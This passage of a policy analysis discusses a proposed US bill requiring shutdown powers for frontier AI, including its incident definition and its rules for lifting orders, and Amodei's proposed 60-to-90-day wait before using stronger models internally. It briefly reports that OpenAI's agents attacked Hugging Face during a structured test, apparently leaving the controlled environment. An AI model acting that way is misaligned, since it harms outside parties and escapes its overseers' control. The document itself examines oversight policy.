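These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users and shut the system down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use these powers in proportion to the danger. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be treated as refused. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

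TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the main objection, that a shutdown could interrupt businesses that depend on the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gentler measures such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Moving work to a backup would help only customers who have a working one.

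The bill also has a gap in how it covers trials. TechRepublic notes that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill, yet the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't make this clear. Its sponsors could fix this by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test.

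The bill also does not set conditions for lifting an order. The Secretary would have to verify that the company had complied and report to Congress, but the company would not know what evidence it would need to restart.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring companies that develop a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before the riskiest internal use, which is helping to build the next model. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

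Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape its rules to suit themselves. The objection has some force, because a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford compliance staff and idle computers more easily than a new rival can. But the waiting period itself would mostly bind companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A rival still catching up would lose less from it, particularly if "much stronger" meant stronger than any existing model rather than just the company's own last one.

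Amodei's waiting period, like the one annawang proposed for all internal use, would be only as useful as the testing done during it. But Amodei's applies only to building the next model, so it could allow a small, closely monitored pilot on other work.
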